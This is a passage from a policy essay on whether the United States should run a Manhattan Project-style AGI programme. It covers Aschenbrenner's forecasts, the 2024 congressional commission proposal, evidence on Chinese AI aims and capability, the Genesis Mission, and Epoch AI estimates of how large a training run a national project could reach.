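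*Against Aschenbrenner* objects instead that his forecast helps to bring about what it describes. If enough officials come to see AI as a struggle for national survival, they will take the extraordinary measures he predicts, and rivals will respond in kind. The piece draws on Nathan Sears, who argued that governments failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century because they put national security above the security of humanity. Sears's history suggests that Aschenbrenner is right about how governments behave, but the objection undermines his claim to be merely describing events. He also argues that since the project is coming anyway, it should start early, and a reader who accepts the forecast has already accepted most of the case for that recommendation.

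### His forecasts by late 2026

Aschenbrenner's forecasts about industry have held up best. In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* he expected the world to invest about $500 billion in AI in 2026, and estimates for the United States alone exceed $700 billion. He expected the largest training cluster to need about one gigawatt by around 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity* lists xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest data center operating in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. He also predicted that Nvidia's revenue would exceed $200 billion in 2025, when he thought mainstream analysts expected $120 billion to $130 billion. The company reported about $216 billion for the financial year that ended in January 2026.

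His revenue forecast was probably too early. He extrapolated that a large technology company such as Google or Microsoft might be earning $100 billion a year from AI by mid-2026. The two best-known specialist developers had not reached that figure by then. Reuters reported in August, citing one unnamed source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion, and Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's was near $70 billion.

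The evidence on automated research is less clear. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that its model Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. That fits the slower of Aschenbrenner's two paths. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind that figure, and the share of work Claude leads doesn't measure how much it speeds up the research. The leading models are also uneven in the way he feared they might be. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, can solve extremely hard problems and still misread what its user wants. His date for AGI, the end of 2027, has not yet arrived.

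In June 2024, Aschenbrenner was confident that American laboratories would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within 12 to 24 months. Nobody outside the intelligence services can check this. Chinese developers have released strong models, but they could have built them through their own research, published work or theft.

Aschenbrenner's political forecast has the least support so far. In November 2026 the American laboratories are still separate companies releasing rival products, and their researchers have not moved to a secure site. He allowed until 2028, so the forecast could still come true. But he also wrote that the project would come "in one form or another", which could cover anything from a full merger to a set of defence contracts. The forecast is worth testing only in its stronger form, in which the leading laboratories work under one authority to build superintelligence,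 and that has not happened yet.

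## The 2024 congressional commission proposal and the evidence on China

Five months after Aschenbrenner published his essays, an official American body recommended a government AGI project. Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report each year on how economic ties with China affect national security. The commission can advise Congress but cannot make policy. On 19 November 2024 its twelve members unanimously submitted their *2024 Report to Congress*, which made 32 recommendations and highlighted ten as the most important. The first of those ten was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

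The commission asked Congress for two specific measures. The first was to give the executive branch broad authority and funding to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Congress usually approves funding one year at a time, so a company that builds a data centre for the government could lose its customer before recovering the cost. Longer contracts reduce that risk. The second was to give the goods an AGI project would need a "DX rating", the Pentagon's highest priority for orders. The commission did not set a budget or a date, choose an agency to run the programme, or explain how anyone would keep the resulting system under control.

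The commission's definition of AGI was also confused. It described systems "as good as or better than" people in every cognitive domain, then added that they would surpass the smartest humans at every task. The journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that these are different goals. A system could match capable people in every domain years before any system outperformed the best physicists and negotiators in their own fields. The second goal is close to superintelligence, and a government might sign contracts for one and end up paying for the other.

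### How a DX rating works

The Pentagon's priority system is based on the Defense Production Act and has two ratings, DO and DX. A company must fill a DO order before any ordinary order that would delay it, and a DX order before both. Suppose a manufacturer has promised its next twelve large transformers to an electricity company, and the government places a DX order for six. If the manufacturer can't meet both delivery dates, the government gets its six first. The manufacturer also passes the rating on to its suppliers of steel and copper wire, who pass it on to theirs. Groves had a similar power during the Manhattan Project.

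Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, explains in Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* that the government still has to pay under a DX rating, which does not allow it to seize private property. But he thought the rating would put the government first in line for every chip Nvidia sold, computing time in existing data centres, the work of companies that prepare training data, and the models themselves. In his view, this came close to command over any resource that officials judged necessary for AGI.

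A DX rating gives some orders priority over others but doesn't increase supply. In 1942 the Manhattan Project had to take scarce materials from shipyards and tank factories. The biggest buyers of advanced AI chips today are American technology companies, so a DX rating would mostly move chips from AI developers outside the programme to those inside it. It also cannot compel TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, to produce more. The rating would make more difference for transformers and turbines, because AI companies compete for them with hospitals, factories and households.

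### The commissioners' reasons

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner who also advised the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that China was "racing towards AGI". Both claims, about AGI's strategic value and China's actions, are premises in the argument for racing.

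Michael Kuiken, who had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, explained it to Axios in February 2025. He thought everyone was heading towards AGI and that the United States had to get there first. He expected the government to work through contracts with AI companies, and correctly noted that the Manhattan Project and Apollo had also relied on contracts with industry. This suggests he wanted something closer to Apollo than to the merged, secret laboratory Aschenbrenner predicted.

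When Axios asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, Kuiken acknowledged risks along the way but said he would rather the American government had the technology than the Chinese one. His answer didn't address whether any government could control it. Asked about regulation, Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said he would worry more if the United States were "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead.

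Kuiken had told the other commissioners to assume that China's progress could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence agencies to report that China was further ahead than expected. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had just surprised many Americans with R1, a model that reasons step by step before it answers. The first Soviet atomic bomb had also come years earlier than the CIA expected.

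But intelligence can also overestimate a rival, as it did with the missile gap. If officials should act as though China may be ahead whatever the evidence suggests, no evidence could persuade them to hold back. This uncertainty is a good reason to spend more on finding out what Chinese laboratories are doing. It supports a crash programme only if the programme itself carries little risk, and the commissioners did not argue that it did.

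### What the critics found missing

Lovely searched the 793-page report for evidence that China was racing to AGI and found none. The few mentions of AGI were all in the recommendation itself. Ball noticed the same lack of evidence and suspected that some commissioners had inserted the proposal to see how the public would react.

The commission had studied Chinese AI more broadly. According to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, it judged China and the United States "neck and neck" in emerging technologies, with the United States ahead in AI models. It counted more than 2,000 undergraduate AI programmes created in China since 2018, and described Chinese plans to use AI for faster military decisions and autonomous weapons. These findings are good reasons to take Chinese AI seriously, but they don't show that China is trying to build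 AGI.

Lovely also listed technical errors, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as a model. The errors suggest that nobody with much knowledge of AI had checked the text, but they don't bear on whether AGI is near or whether China wants it. The lack of evidence that China was racing is far more serious, because the commission had held six hearings with 59 witnesses and received classified briefings. If the commission had strong evidence, its leading recommendation was the obvious place to present it. Even if the evidence was secret, the commissioners could have said that they had seen some.

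Ball objected to the plan itself, raising questions that the commission had not answered. Like Maxwell Tabarrok, he asked whether AGI was more like electricity than like the atomic bomb. He also asked who would choose between the laboratories' different technical approaches, whether their many foreign employees could work on a secret American project, and how the government would combine the companies while its lawyers were trying to break some of them up.

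One of his doubts has weakened. In November 2024 he suspected that the next generation of large models would disappoint and that developers might not need $100 billion data centres. Companies have since kept building at that scale, and their models have kept improving. But they did so with private money, which gives more force to his question about what a government would add.

### What happened to the proposal

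Congress does not appear to have acted on the commission's proposal. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, lawmakers were busy with a budget bill. The defence act that Congress passed that December told the Pentagon to set up a committee to study AGI and other advanced systems, a much smaller step. By November 2026, members of both parties were pushing for stricter chip export controls in that year's defence bill (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

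The following year, the commission made 28 recommendations, according to ANSI's *U.S.-China Economic Security Review Commission Releases 2025 Report to Congress* (2025). Its focus had moved to quantum technology, where it wanted a national effort called "Quantum First". It made a similar argument about the power that would go to whoever led the field. Artificial intelligence appears only in brackets in the passage quoted in Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

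The commission published its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* on 18 November 2026, with Schriver as chair and Kuiken as vice chair. The report's two technology chapters cover China's use of data and its attempt to control every layer of AI production, from silicon wafers to model weights. Radio Free Asia reported 30 recommendations, with AI, chips and data security as the main themes. Kuiken's emphasis had also changed. In August he told Reuters, according to the Chinese news site Guancha, that the commission's most important recommendation was a national data strategy. The commission argued that American companies had nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China was collecting data from factories, hospitals and transport that nobody could copy from a website.

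The commissioners' recent work describes a contest over chips, data and industrial robots, which fits the evidence on China better than their 2024 recommendation did. This does not prove that they have given up on an AGI programme.

### What the Chinese government wants

American officials most often cite the New Generation AI Development Plan, which China's cabinet, the State Council, published in 2017. The plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, with a core AI industry worth a trillion yuan (about $140 billion at recent exchange rates). That is an ambitious industrial target, but a government that expected AGI to transform the world economy would hardly have measured success by the size of its AI industry.

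The plan also predates large language models, so it is poor evidence of what Chinese leaders think now. The "AI Plus" initiative, which the State Council set out in August 2025, is a better guide. It called for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Officials can meet those targets with models that fall well short of AGI.

Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". Chan (2026) explains in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that they want AI in manufacturing, health care, education and government services, and above all in physical machines such as robots and cars, where China's factories give it an advantage. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) reached a similar conclusion, finding that people in Beijing talk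 about economic and industrial uses of AI, while those in Washington sometimes talk about a race to AGI.

Those who think China is racing have some support for their view. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, told officials to pay attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*. This is the usual Chinese term for AGI, although it can also mean general-purpose AI of the kind that already exists. Chan acknowledges that DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about trying to build AGI. A government that had secretly decided to race would also have good reason to keep talking publicly about using AI in hospitals and factories.

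The companies' aims are evidence that someone in China wants AGI, but they don't show that the state does, just as OpenAI's pursuit of AGI since its founding doesn't show that the US government has an AGI programme. *Forged in a Knife Fight* (Lin, 2026) attributes China's rise in AI as much to brutal competition between its companies as to direction from Beijing. Rival companies would be as hard to combine into a single project in China as in the United States.

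A secret race is harder to rule out, but it should leave traces. Many of China's best laboratories publish detailed reports on how they built their models and let anyone download the weights. A government racing for a decisive strategic advantage would be foolish to allow this. If these laboratories suddenly stopped publishing, that would be a reason to reconsider, much as American physicists' silence alerted Georgy Flyorov in 1942.

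Two committees of the House of Representatives see open publication as a different kind of strategy. In a November 2026 report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China argued that Beijing supports the release of free models to make other countries depend on them. They compared these models to the cheap Huawei telephone network equipment that American carriers bought for years and then had to remove at great public expense. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* lists Airbnb and DoorDash among American companies using Chinese models. The committee chairmen wanted to ban such models from federal systems and develop American alternatives. If they are right, China is competing hard with the United States for customers.

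Judging by the available evidence, the Chinese state wants to lead in AI but has not made AGI its goal, though outsiders can be only moderately confident of this. When the commission sent a delegation to China in July 2026, its first in seven years, Kuiken complained that the delegation could not arrange many of the meetings it had asked for. Denis Simon, who has long studied Chinese technology, told Reuters that Beijing sees the commission as a participant in policy rather than a neutral investigator, so Chinese executives had little to gain from speaking frankly to it.

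### What Chinese laboratories can do

A country can want AGI without being able to build it first, so capability needs separate evidence. Measures of the gap between American and Chinese models give different impressions. Stanford University's 2025 AI Index compared the best model from each country on a public ranking in which users vote for the answer they prefer. The American lead fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Epoch AI, which combines results from many tests, found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023. Both findings can be true, because once models are good enough for everyday questions, users struggle to tell them apart, even when one is much better at long and difficult tasks. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that China's best models were still "several months or more" behind, and that the American lead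 included long tasks that models carry out on their own. Such a lag would matter far more in an intelligence explosion than in ordinary commercial competition.

The countries differ much more in money and computing power. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, which averages about nine times Alibaba's yearly figure for each company. Chinese state funds close only part of this gap. RAND mentions an $8.2 billion fund for AI start-ups, and Chan mentions a $138 billion national venture capital fund, which is not only for AI. American export controls also keep the most advanced chips out of China, although UA.News' *US Commission* (2026), relaying CNBC, reports that Chinese companies had rented Nvidia chips in data centres in Malaysia and elsewhere. In November 2026, the commission still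 judged the gap in computing power to be significant.

China is trying hard to make its own chips, an effort Chan describes as "Manhattan Project-like". Its current five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome the export controls. Domestic companies supplied nearly 41% of the AI chips sold in China in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held at least 90% of the market before 2023. But individual Chinese chips are well behind Nvidia's best. Chinese factories cannot buy the Dutch machines that print the finest circuits using extreme ultraviolet light, so they have to make several passes with older machines, which ruins more chips and raises the cost of the rest. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but its commercial use is probably years away.

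Chinese developers have stayed close despite having far less computing power, partly because they use it efficiently, for example with designs that activate only part of a model for each word it processes. They also use distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other Chinese laboratories of doing this with its models on a large scale, and the House committees concluded that much of China's apparent progress depends on it. Chan thinks distillation is serious but cannot explain all of that progress, because it improves a model only so far and American researchers recognise original work in the Chinese laboratories' papers.

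This dispute matters to the case for racing. Distillation can keep a company close behind the leader, but a company cannot take the lead by copying alone. If the House committees are right about how much China copies, China is further from winning a race than its models make it appear. American companies could also respond by getting better at detecting the accounts that collect their models' answers, which would cost less than a national AGI project. If Chan is right, China has more ability of its own, and the United States could not count on keeping its lead by guarding its models.

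Limited computing power also makes Chinese intentions harder to judge. Chan attributes the focus on efficiency and practical uses partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A laboratory without the chips or money to train the largest models will concentrate on something else whether or not it wants AGI. The same Chinese companies might behave differently if they had as many chips as their American competitors.

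### If the United States launched a project

Even if China is not racing now, it might start in response to an American programme. The chip controls are the best available guide to how China would respond. China had planned since 2014 to become a leader in semiconductors, but Chan writes that American restrictions turned this into an urgent national effort. The first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC's factories and kept the most advanced Dutch chipmaking machines out of China. The Biden administration restricted sales of AI chips and chipmaking tools in 2022 and 2023. Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the short run but may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the longer run.

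The comparison is inexact because the controls forced Chinese companies to replace something they were already using, while an American AGI project wouldn't directly deprive them of anything. But the commission's recommendation was public, so Chinese leaders could read it too. If the project's stated purpose were to reach a decisive technology before China, they would have to consider what the United States meant to do with that technology.

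Present figures might also understate how formidable a Chinese crash programme would be. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American developers struggle to connect new data centres to the grid. Ball quotes the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who thought in 2024 that China could build a gigawatt data centre in six months and fill it with chips now scattered among many companies, though it had not yet tried. RAND noted that China was distributing its AI chips inefficiently. If the government gathered them in one place, it could train a much larger model than any Chinese company can today, although it would still have fewer and weaker chips than the United States. Ball doubted that the United States was sure to win a race run by governments, because China can build quickly on command, while the American advantage lies in private companies.

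Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the United States and China, including races to adopt AI in the economy and the armed forces and to supply it to the rest of the world. An American project focused only on AGI could neglect the races China has chosen. In line with this, Chan advised Congress to keep export controls but put more effort into electricity supply, open American models and computing power for universities.

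### Who gains from the story of a race

Even if the evidence that China is racing to AGI is thin, many people in Washington believe it, perhaps partly because the belief is useful to companies. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* draws on research by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and the article's author into how technology companies have used the idea since 2017, the year of China's AI plan.

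They found that companies have cited China in support of different policies. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, whose company was under investigation for its handling of users' data, told senators that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would cause Americans to fall behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, cited the threat from China to argue for more military spending on AI. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and Palantir and Scale both won large contracts. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, ran a full-page newspaper ad telling the president that America had to win "the AI War".

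Some people support the story for reasons other than money. Transformer also describes a group of officials and researchers in and around the Biden administration who believed that AGI might come soon and give its first owner lasting dominance. Some of them had come from organisations concerned with catastrophic risks. The group's beliefs helped bring about the chip export controls, which cost Nvidia a large part of its business in China. The article accepts that some advocates are sincere, and discloses that Transformer's main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, paid for some of the research institutes and fellowships that shaped those policies.

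A company with an interest in the outcome can still be right, so its motive is only a reason to check its claims. Some of those claims are poorly supported. Wang told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. If he meant total spending, investment figures since then strongly suggest that the United States spends more. Helberg has worked with Palantir, but the problem with his statement that China was racing to AGI is that the commission's report doesn't support it.

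Zuckerberg's warning has held up better. He had an obvious interest in telling senators that Chinese technology companies were a serious competitive threat, but by 2026 developers preferred Alibaba's free models to Meta's. However, he was describing a commercial threat, and the fact that he was right about it did not show that regulating facial recognition would have been a mistake.

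## The Genesis Mission and the cost of a full-scale national project

Congress did not act on the commission's proposal for an AGI programme, but a year later President Trump launched a different AI programme. His executive order of 24 November 2025, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), states that America is in a race for global dominance in AI and needs a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order does not mention AGI. It directs the Department of Energy, whose laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, to build an AI platform for scientific research.

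The platform will combine government supercomputers and rented cloud computing with scientific data that federal agencies have gathered over decades. Researchers will use the data to train models for particular sciences, and AI agents will test hypotheses, run simulations and direct robotic laboratories. A chemist could ask an agent to search thousands of candidate alloys, simulate the best ones and have a robot make a few. Genesis could succeed without bringing AGI any closer, because an agent could do this work well and still be unable to do most human work.

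The Department of Energy's launch statement, *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), set a goal of doubling the productivity and influence of American science and engineering within ten years, but gave no way to measure progress. Darío Gil, the department's under secretary for science, leads the mission, which draws on 17 national laboratories and about 40,000 scientists, engineers and technical staff. In December 2025, 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, signed memorandums of understanding to collaborate on research (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations*, 2025), but they remain competitors. Genesis has public money and some central direction of federal laboratories, but it has no authority over the companies that build frontier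 AI, and the order gives it no special claim on scarce chips or turbines.

### What Genesis delivered in its first year

The order gave the department 60 days to propose at least 20 scientific challenges, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The department published 26 challenges on 12 February, as Zhang (2026) reported in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*. In June its nuclear weapons agency, the NNSA (2026), announced Aires Tide, a flight test vehicle that engineers designed with AI and supercomputers. The agency called it the platform's first tangible demonstration.

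In July, after several delays, officials showed the platform at a summit in Washington. According to FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (2026), the demonstration was a pre-recorded video, which disappointed some of the audience. The platform lets researchers from different institutions use a single login and choose among commercial AI models without waiting for a purchase to go through.

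By October the department had chosen 297 projects, most of them by small teams. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that twelve larger ones shared $159 million for work on subjects such as fusion, RNA structures and the extraction of rare-earth elements. The Department of Energy's announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026), uses Trump's new name for AI, "Super Intelligence", but the aim of Genesis has not changed.

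Most of these projects are only months old, so it is too early to tell whether they have sped up any science. The first annual report, due on 24 November 2026, must cover measurable scientific advances and would be a better test than the number of awards.

The Genesis Mission's funding is modest for a programme compared to the Manhattan Project. The Department of Energy announced the first roughly $320 million in December 2025 (Department of Energy, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science*, 2025). By November 2026, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion, and industry had promised $2.5 billion in forms such as computing time and access to models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Japan became the first foreign partner in June 2026, and the two governments plan to spend $500 million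 each over five years if future budgets allow (Department of Energy, *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership*, 2026).

Both chambers of Congress rejected a $1.2 billion request for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee's draft included about $468 million for Genesis work. Gil told FedScoop that a shortage of money was keeping Genesis from having the impact it should.

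Some of the money may also come from other research. Kovac (2026), in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, reported that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027. Gil has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis, according to Zhang's *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (2026). If agencies are relabeling existing grants, the new spending is less than $5 billion. Even if all the money is new, the agencies and companies together have promised about $7.5 billion, while a project that took the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP would cost about $122 billion a year.

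### China's science-computing platform

On 23 December 2025, a month after Trump's order, China's national supercomputing network unveiled an AI agent for scientific computing. A researcher describes a task in ordinary language, and the agent divides it into steps, finds computing time, runs the simulations, analyses the results and writes a report. It could cut some tasks from a day to about an hour, according to Xinhua's *China launches scientific-computing agent for supercomputing network* (2025).

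China probably did not build its new AI science system to take on Genesis, although the headline of The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), a South China Morning Post report, presented it that way. *China aggregates national HPC and science networks to rival Trumps Genesis Mission* (Griffin, 2025) dates the underlying network to 2023 and its official unveiling to April 2024, well before Genesis existed. Engineers could hardly have designed and connected the new agent in a month. Chinese officials may have chosen the launch date with Genesis in mind, but no public evidence shows that they did.

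China has since expanded the network quickly. In April 2026 the computer maker Sugon opened a cluster of 60,000 AI processors in Zhengzhou, which China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) describes as the country's largest for AI in science. The Star's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026) mentions Genesis as a comparable American effort but not as the cause of the expansion. Both governments wanted AI for their scientists and had reasons to fund it even without a rival. Neither platform is good evidence of a race to AGI. Even if each of Sugon's processors matched an Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip, the cluster would have only a fifth of the computing power of Colossus 1, one of xAI's data centres in Memphis.

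### From a share of GDP to a training run

In *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated how large a model a US national project could train by the end of 2027. They neither recommended nor predicted such a project. In their scenario, the government starts the project, gathers the AI chips now spread among private companies, and spends the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Moon programme did at its peak. The Manhattan Project's share, 0.4%, is about $122 billion a year. The Moon programme's share, 0.8%, includes all of NASA's spending and is about $244 billion a year.

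Their calculation uses the larger sum, spent every year for three years, with a fifth set aside for costs other than hardware. In 2025 each dollar spent on H100s bought about 22 billion arithmetic operations per second, and they assumed that this figure would rise by 30% a year. Three years of spending would therefore buy about four times as much computing power as the first year's spending alone (1 + 1.3 + 1.69). The total would be equivalent to roughly 17 million H100s.

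They then assumed that all these chips would train one model for 100 days. The chips would run at 40% of their theoretical top speed, because chips in a large cluster lose much of their time waiting for data. They would also use 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which makes the arithmetic less precise but doubles its speed. One hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the whole calculation is:

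0.8 × $244 billion × 3.99 × 22 billion × 8.64 million × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so this run would be about 5,700 times as large. Berg and Ho put the multiple at about 10,000, which better fits their main estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ operations.

They also made an estimate based on the supply of chips. The United States had about $99 billion worth of AI hardware in 2025, and from the trend in Nvidia's sales they expected it to add about $230 billion worth a year. A project that took over most of this would have the equivalent of 27 million H100s. They estimated that the resulting run would use 3 × 10²⁹ operations, but the speed and precision used in the first calculation give about 1.8 × 10²⁹.

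| | 0.4% of GDP | 0.8% of GDP | Most AI chips in the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending | $122 billion | $244 billion | About $230 billion, plus existing chips |
| Chips (H100 equivalents) | About 9 million | About 17 million | 27 million |
| Operations in a 100-day run | 6 × 10²⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 1.8 × 10²⁹ |
| Multiple of GPT-4 | About 2,800 | About 5,700 | About 8,800 |

The training run in each of the three columns is more than a hundred times as large as that of Grok 3, the largest known model when Berg and Ho wrote. They thought a national project could reach this scale about two years earlier than companies would on their own.

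The estimate covers only the computing power a government could assemble, and it assumes plentiful investment and political support. Developers normally scale up their training runs in steps and use smaller experiments to find problems. A project that tried to grow a thousandfold in two and a half years would have time for few such steps. Berg and Ho cite OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which took longer and needed far more human effort than expected. They also note that a war over Taiwan, one of the likelier reasons for a government to start a crash programme, could cut off the supply of chips.

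### Electricity for the run

Berg and Ho estimate that 27 million H100 equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average use of 5.7 gigawatts. They start with the power draw of a server with eight H100s, 10,200 watts, add 10% for cooling and other overheads, and assume that chips become 40% more energy-efficient each year.

The figure is probably too low, because it seems to be based on the assumption that a chip running at 40% of its top speed uses only 40% of its full power. Chips that are waiting for data still draw a good deal of electricity. Without that reduction, the project would need about 18 gigawatts, while the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026 had less than one.

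This weakens their conclusion that power would be less of an obstacle than chips. Companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027, which would cover the lower figure but less than half of the higher one. Power plants of more than three gigawatts have typically taken about five years to build. Berg and Ho suggest that the government could also requisition electricity from plants near a data centre, but a DX rating would not be enough for that, since it does not let the government take what others own. The project could instead spread the run over several sites to avoid bringing all the power to one place, but it would have to send enormous amounts of data between them.

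### Companies have overtaken the Manhattan Project

After reporting results for the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, up 77% on 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Berg and Ho's figures imply an American GDP of $30.5 trillion, so the planned spending is about 2.4% of GDP, six times the Manhattan Project's peak share and three times NASA's. The $725 billion is also almost exactly what Berg and Ho's larger project would have spent in three years.

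Some of this money pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and some is spent abroad, where all four companies have data centres. But if only a third of the total went to American AI, it would equal the larger project's $244 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts worldwide capital spending on AI alone at close to $1 trillion a year.

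Private companies have not pooled their chips to train one model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s. The five best-equipped American developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest was used to recommend videos and advertisements, run smaller companies' models or serve other branches of science and industry. Under Berg and Ho's assumptions, if OpenAI had stopped serving customers and used every chip it had for one 100-day training run, it could have performed about 1.2 × 10²⁸ operations. That is about 550 times the total used to train GPT-4, but less than a tenth of what their project could reach.

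### What a state could still add

Pooling these chips is the one step a government could take that the market would not. Berg and Ho calculate that it would multiply the largest developer's computing power by four or five, even with no new money. Epoch AI's later figures suggest a factor of three or four if the project combined only the five leading laboratories. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, so pooling would bring the next models forward by about a year.

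A government could do this only once. Afterwards the project would have to buy new chips from the same factories as before. It would also have to decide what to do about the laboratories' customers, who use many of the chips a large training run would need and whose payments help fund the next ones. If the government switched off popular AI services to train a bigger model, it would have to replace that income, and it would take a useful tool away from the firms it wanted to make more competitive.

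Extra public money would have less effect. The rental price of AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026 because demand exceeded supply. If a government had joined the bidding with another $122 billion, part of that money would only have raised prices further. Public money would matter more if private investment faltered. The large cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on data centres. Epoch AI expects the leading laboratories to run out of spare computing power to rent within a few years, after which they could keep growing as fast only if worldwide investment more than doubled every year. Companies could not afford that unless AI greatly accelerated economic growth, but a government could borrow enough to fund it for a year or two.

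A government would use its authority better by helping data centres get electricity. It can speed up permits, settle disputes over power lines and give them priority for transformers. It can do all this without merging the laboratories, and private developers would benefit as much as a national project would.

The government can also pay for work that companies have little reason to do, and Genesis is a sensible start. No company would spend years upgrading particle accelerators or cleaning up decades of federal data for other people's scientists to use. Tech Policy Press reports that Gil has also complained about a gap in the government's AI supercomputing capacity. But in the order, Trump asked for secure computers and careful vetting of users, and not for research on how to keep advanced AI under human control. One per cent of the four companies' planned spending, about $7 billion, would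 pay for a great deal of such research. That is close to the total that agencies and companies have promised Genesis so far.

### The case against pooling

Merging the laboratories would end the competition that has shown which developers use their chips well. At the end of 2025 Meta owned more AI computing power than OpenAI rented, but it used much of it for advertising and recommendations, and it was still trying to catch up. Anthropic had less computing power than OpenAI, but its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026. An official who merged the laboratories in 2024 might well have built the project around OpenAI and ended Anthropic's separate work. Developers can also get chips from each other without a merger. In 2026 xAI agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 to Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates the price, including part of a second data centre,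 at up to $15 billion a year.

A single authority can keep rival teams. The Manhattan Project pursued five ways of making fissile material, and the government later founded Livermore to compete with Los Alamos. But to keep rival teams, the director of a national AI project would have to continue funding a team that seemed to be losing and give it chips that the leading team wanted. Private investors who believe in the losing team can fund it regardless of the director's opinion.

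Merging the teams would also take time. The laboratories use different chips, including Nvidia's, Google's and Amazon's, and software written for one kind needs a lot of work to run well on another. They also have different training methods and managers, and some researchers would resign rather than work for the government or a former rival. The scientists who came to Los Alamos in 1943 had no competing products to abandon. Since pooling gains about a year, a merger that delayed research by a year would gain nothing. Berg and Ho's estimate does not include any such delay.

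A single project could also fail all at once. If its leaders chose the wrong design for an enormous training run, no other American laboratory would have tried the alternative. A spy inside it could steal the best work of every laboratory, and a saboteur could halt all of it. Supporters can fairly answer that one site is easier to guard than five companies, and a government that believed its laboratories were already leaking secrets might accept the risk. But the project would still depend on Congress for money. Since October 2026 the Department of Energy has been running on a temporary budget that expires on 11 December, and Genesis cannot plan its next year until Congress agrees on a new one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google can keep training their models in the meantime because their funding does not depend on that vote.

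## Models and games of an AI race

A national project that merged the American laboratories might lengthen their lead over China, but it might also frighten China into racing harder. There are too few historical cases to show which effect would matter more. Economists and political scientists have therefore built mathematical models of races in which precautions slow the competitors down, and other researchers have watched people play games that simulate such races.

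### How competition could reduce safety

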